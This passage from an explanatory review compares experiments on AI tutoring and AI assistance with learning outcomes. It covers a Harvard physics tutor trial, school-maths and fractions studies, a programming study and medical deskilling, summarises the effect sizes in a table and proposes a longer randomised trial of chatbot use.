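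Students can also learn more from an AI tutor than in a class. *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2024) compared an AI tutor with a Harvard physics class in the autumn of 2023. Each of the 194 students took one lesson from the AI at home and another in class. Half started with the AI and half with the class, and they swapped after a week. They took a test before and after each lesson. The class was a demanding comparison because it used active learning, in which students solve problems and discuss them instead of listening to a lecture.

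The published paper, *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), reports that students learned more from the AI than in class, and in less time. Shimabukuro (2025) gives the median test scores as 4.5 after the AI lesson and 3.5 after the class, with an effect size between 0.73 and 1.3, which is very large by the standards of educational research.

Kestin and colleagues built the tutor on the same teaching principles as the class, so the result is weak evidence about students using an ordinary chatbot. Students also used the tutor at home and could go at their own pace, which may explain some of the advantage. In the Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024), the researchers recommend using the tutor to introduce difficult material, leaving class time for harder problems and group work.

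Trials in surgical training found a similar but smaller effect. *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction* combined four studies with 268 trainees and found that experts rated those who learned simulated operations from an AI tutor slightly higher than those taught by a person. The reviewers had low certainty in the result.

Kestin's tutor produced a gain while Bastani's only avoided a loss, perhaps partly because the control groups differed. Bastani's control students had the textbook and had to do every practice problem themselves, which is a good way to prepare for an exam on similar problems. Kestin's had to follow a class at the class's pace. The students and the subjects they studied also differed, so the results don't show that one tutor was better than the other.

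### The experiments side by side

The table shows the experiments' results on a common scale where possible. A negative effect size means people who had used AI did worse on the unaided test.

| Experiment | Task | Use of AI | Control group | Time before the test | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, 1 | Fractions | 12 problems | Same problems, alone | None | −0.45 |
| Liu and colleagues, 2 | Fractions | 11 problems | Same problems, with solutions to earlier ones | None | −0.20 |
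| Liu and colleagues, 3 | Reading | 5 questions | Same questions, with general tips | None | −0.42 |
| Shen and Tamkin | New programming library | Up to 35 minutes | Same tasks, with web search | None | −0.74 |
| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Base | School mathematics | Practice in four sessions | Notes and textbook | Exam followed practice | 17% lower marks |
| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Tutor | School mathematics | Practice in four sessions | Notes and textbook | Exam followed practice | About zero |
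| Kestin and colleagues | Physics | One lesson | Active-learning class | Test followed lesson | +0.73 to +1.3 |
| Rani and colleagues | Fake news | Three sessions in four weeks | None | None, and two weeks | Unknown without controls |
| Kosmyna and colleagues | Essays | Three sessions | Wrote without tools | Until the fourth session | No usable estimate |

The smallest negative effect, −0.20, is probably the most trustworthy, because it comes from the largest of Liu and colleagues' experiments, whose design corrected a known flaw. An effect of that size would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. The larger effect among the programmers makes sense, because their quiz covered only things they could have learned in the previous half hour, while adults doing fractions could draw on years of schooling.

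### Learning less and losing a skill

The programmers in Shen and Tamkin's study started with no knowledge of Trio, and those who used AI learned less about it than the controls did. Bastani's pupils were also still learning the material on their test. These results are a serious warning for schools and for employers who train beginners, but they don't show that AI takes away knowledge or skills people already have.

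To show that, researchers need people who already have a skill, a test of it before they use AI, and a similar group that goes without AI. Liu and colleagues' second experiment comes closest. In the combined figures for everyone in the AI group, the solve rate fell by about 4 percentage points between the easy problems at the start and the test at the end, while the controls' rate rose by 1 point.

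Adults are unlikely to have forgotten how to subtract fractions in a quarter of an hour. Those who had used AI may simply have been less warmed up than people who had just done 11 problems by hand, or they may have been annoyed at losing it. The controls lost a sidebar too, but theirs only showed solutions they had already seen, which is a much smaller loss than an AI that does the work.

Liu and colleagues propose that instant answers could have a more lasting effect by changing people's sense of how long a task should take. Ten minutes on a problem would then feel like a chore, so people would turn to the AI again, and the feeling would grow. They also suggest that people who never struggle alone don't find out what they are capable of, which would be a failure of metacognition. Both ideas are plausible, and either could matter more than a few points on a fractions test. But the researchers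 tested everyone immediately, so the effect might have worn off within hours.

The best-known evidence of experts losing a skill comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), cited by both Rani and colleagues and Liu and colleagues, reported that doctors performing colonoscopies became worse at finding disease unaided after a period of working with AI. These doctors already had the skill and needed it for their patients. However, the study was observational, so other changes in those hospitals could have contributed. The AI also marked suspicious areas on a video image, which is very different from answering questions as a chatbot does.

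Sometimes the benefit of using AI doesn't last, which people can mistake for harm. Shen and Tamkin cite research by Wu and colleagues in which people wrote better posts and emails with AI but did no better on later tasks without it. They lost the AI's help, but their own ability hadn't declined.

### How little lasts longer than an afternoon

Most of these researchers tested people within minutes of taking the AI away. After a longer delay, the losses could be smaller if they come from irritation or a lack of warm-up, or larger if people remember things better when they work them out themselves. Liu and colleagues mention a randomised trial by Barcaui (2025) in which undergraduates retained less after doing coursework with ChatGPT, which makes larger losses more likely for new material.

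*PAUSE* (2026) cites the longest record, an analysis of 3.2 million exchanges with a tutoring program over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on the kinds of problem a chatbot could solve for them, and they later did worse on supervised questions that tested what they remembered. The supervision makes this stronger evidence than any questionnaire. But it isn't an experiment, because nobody assigned the students to use ChatGPT, and analysts have to infer that they did from how quickly they finished.

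Even the longest studies involved little use of AI. Kosmyna and colleagues ran four writing sessions over four months, and Rani and colleagues' month-long study included three conversations with a chatbot, each about four news items. Many people now use AI more than that in a day. They also use systems that do more of the work. Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents, which can complete a task with hardly any human involvement, to reduce learning more than the chat assistant they tested.

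Very few of these tests measured critical thinking. Judging news items is a fair test of it, and the SAT reading questions partly test it, but the rest covered fractions, physics, school mathematics, programming and essay writing. None of them measured suspending judgment the way the July study did. Participants in Rani and colleagues' study had to choose "real" or "fake". Shen and Tamkin disqualified the one programmer who left four quiz questions blank, because that person had misunderstood the format and run out of time.

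Some of the missing evidence may be in the public data from Rani and colleagues, who asked for a confidence rating with every judgment. An analyst could check whether people were still confident when they misjudged fake items without AI, and whether this got worse between the first session and the last.

For a direct test, researchers could randomly ask half of a large group to avoid chatbots for three months while the rest used them as usual. Everyone would take a supervised quiz without AI at the start, at the end and a month later, with the same stakes for each question as in the July study. If regular use lowers people's threshold for answering, the chatbot users should come to say "I don't know" less often than the others at the same level of confidence. The hardest part would probably be persuading people to give up chatbots and checking that they had.
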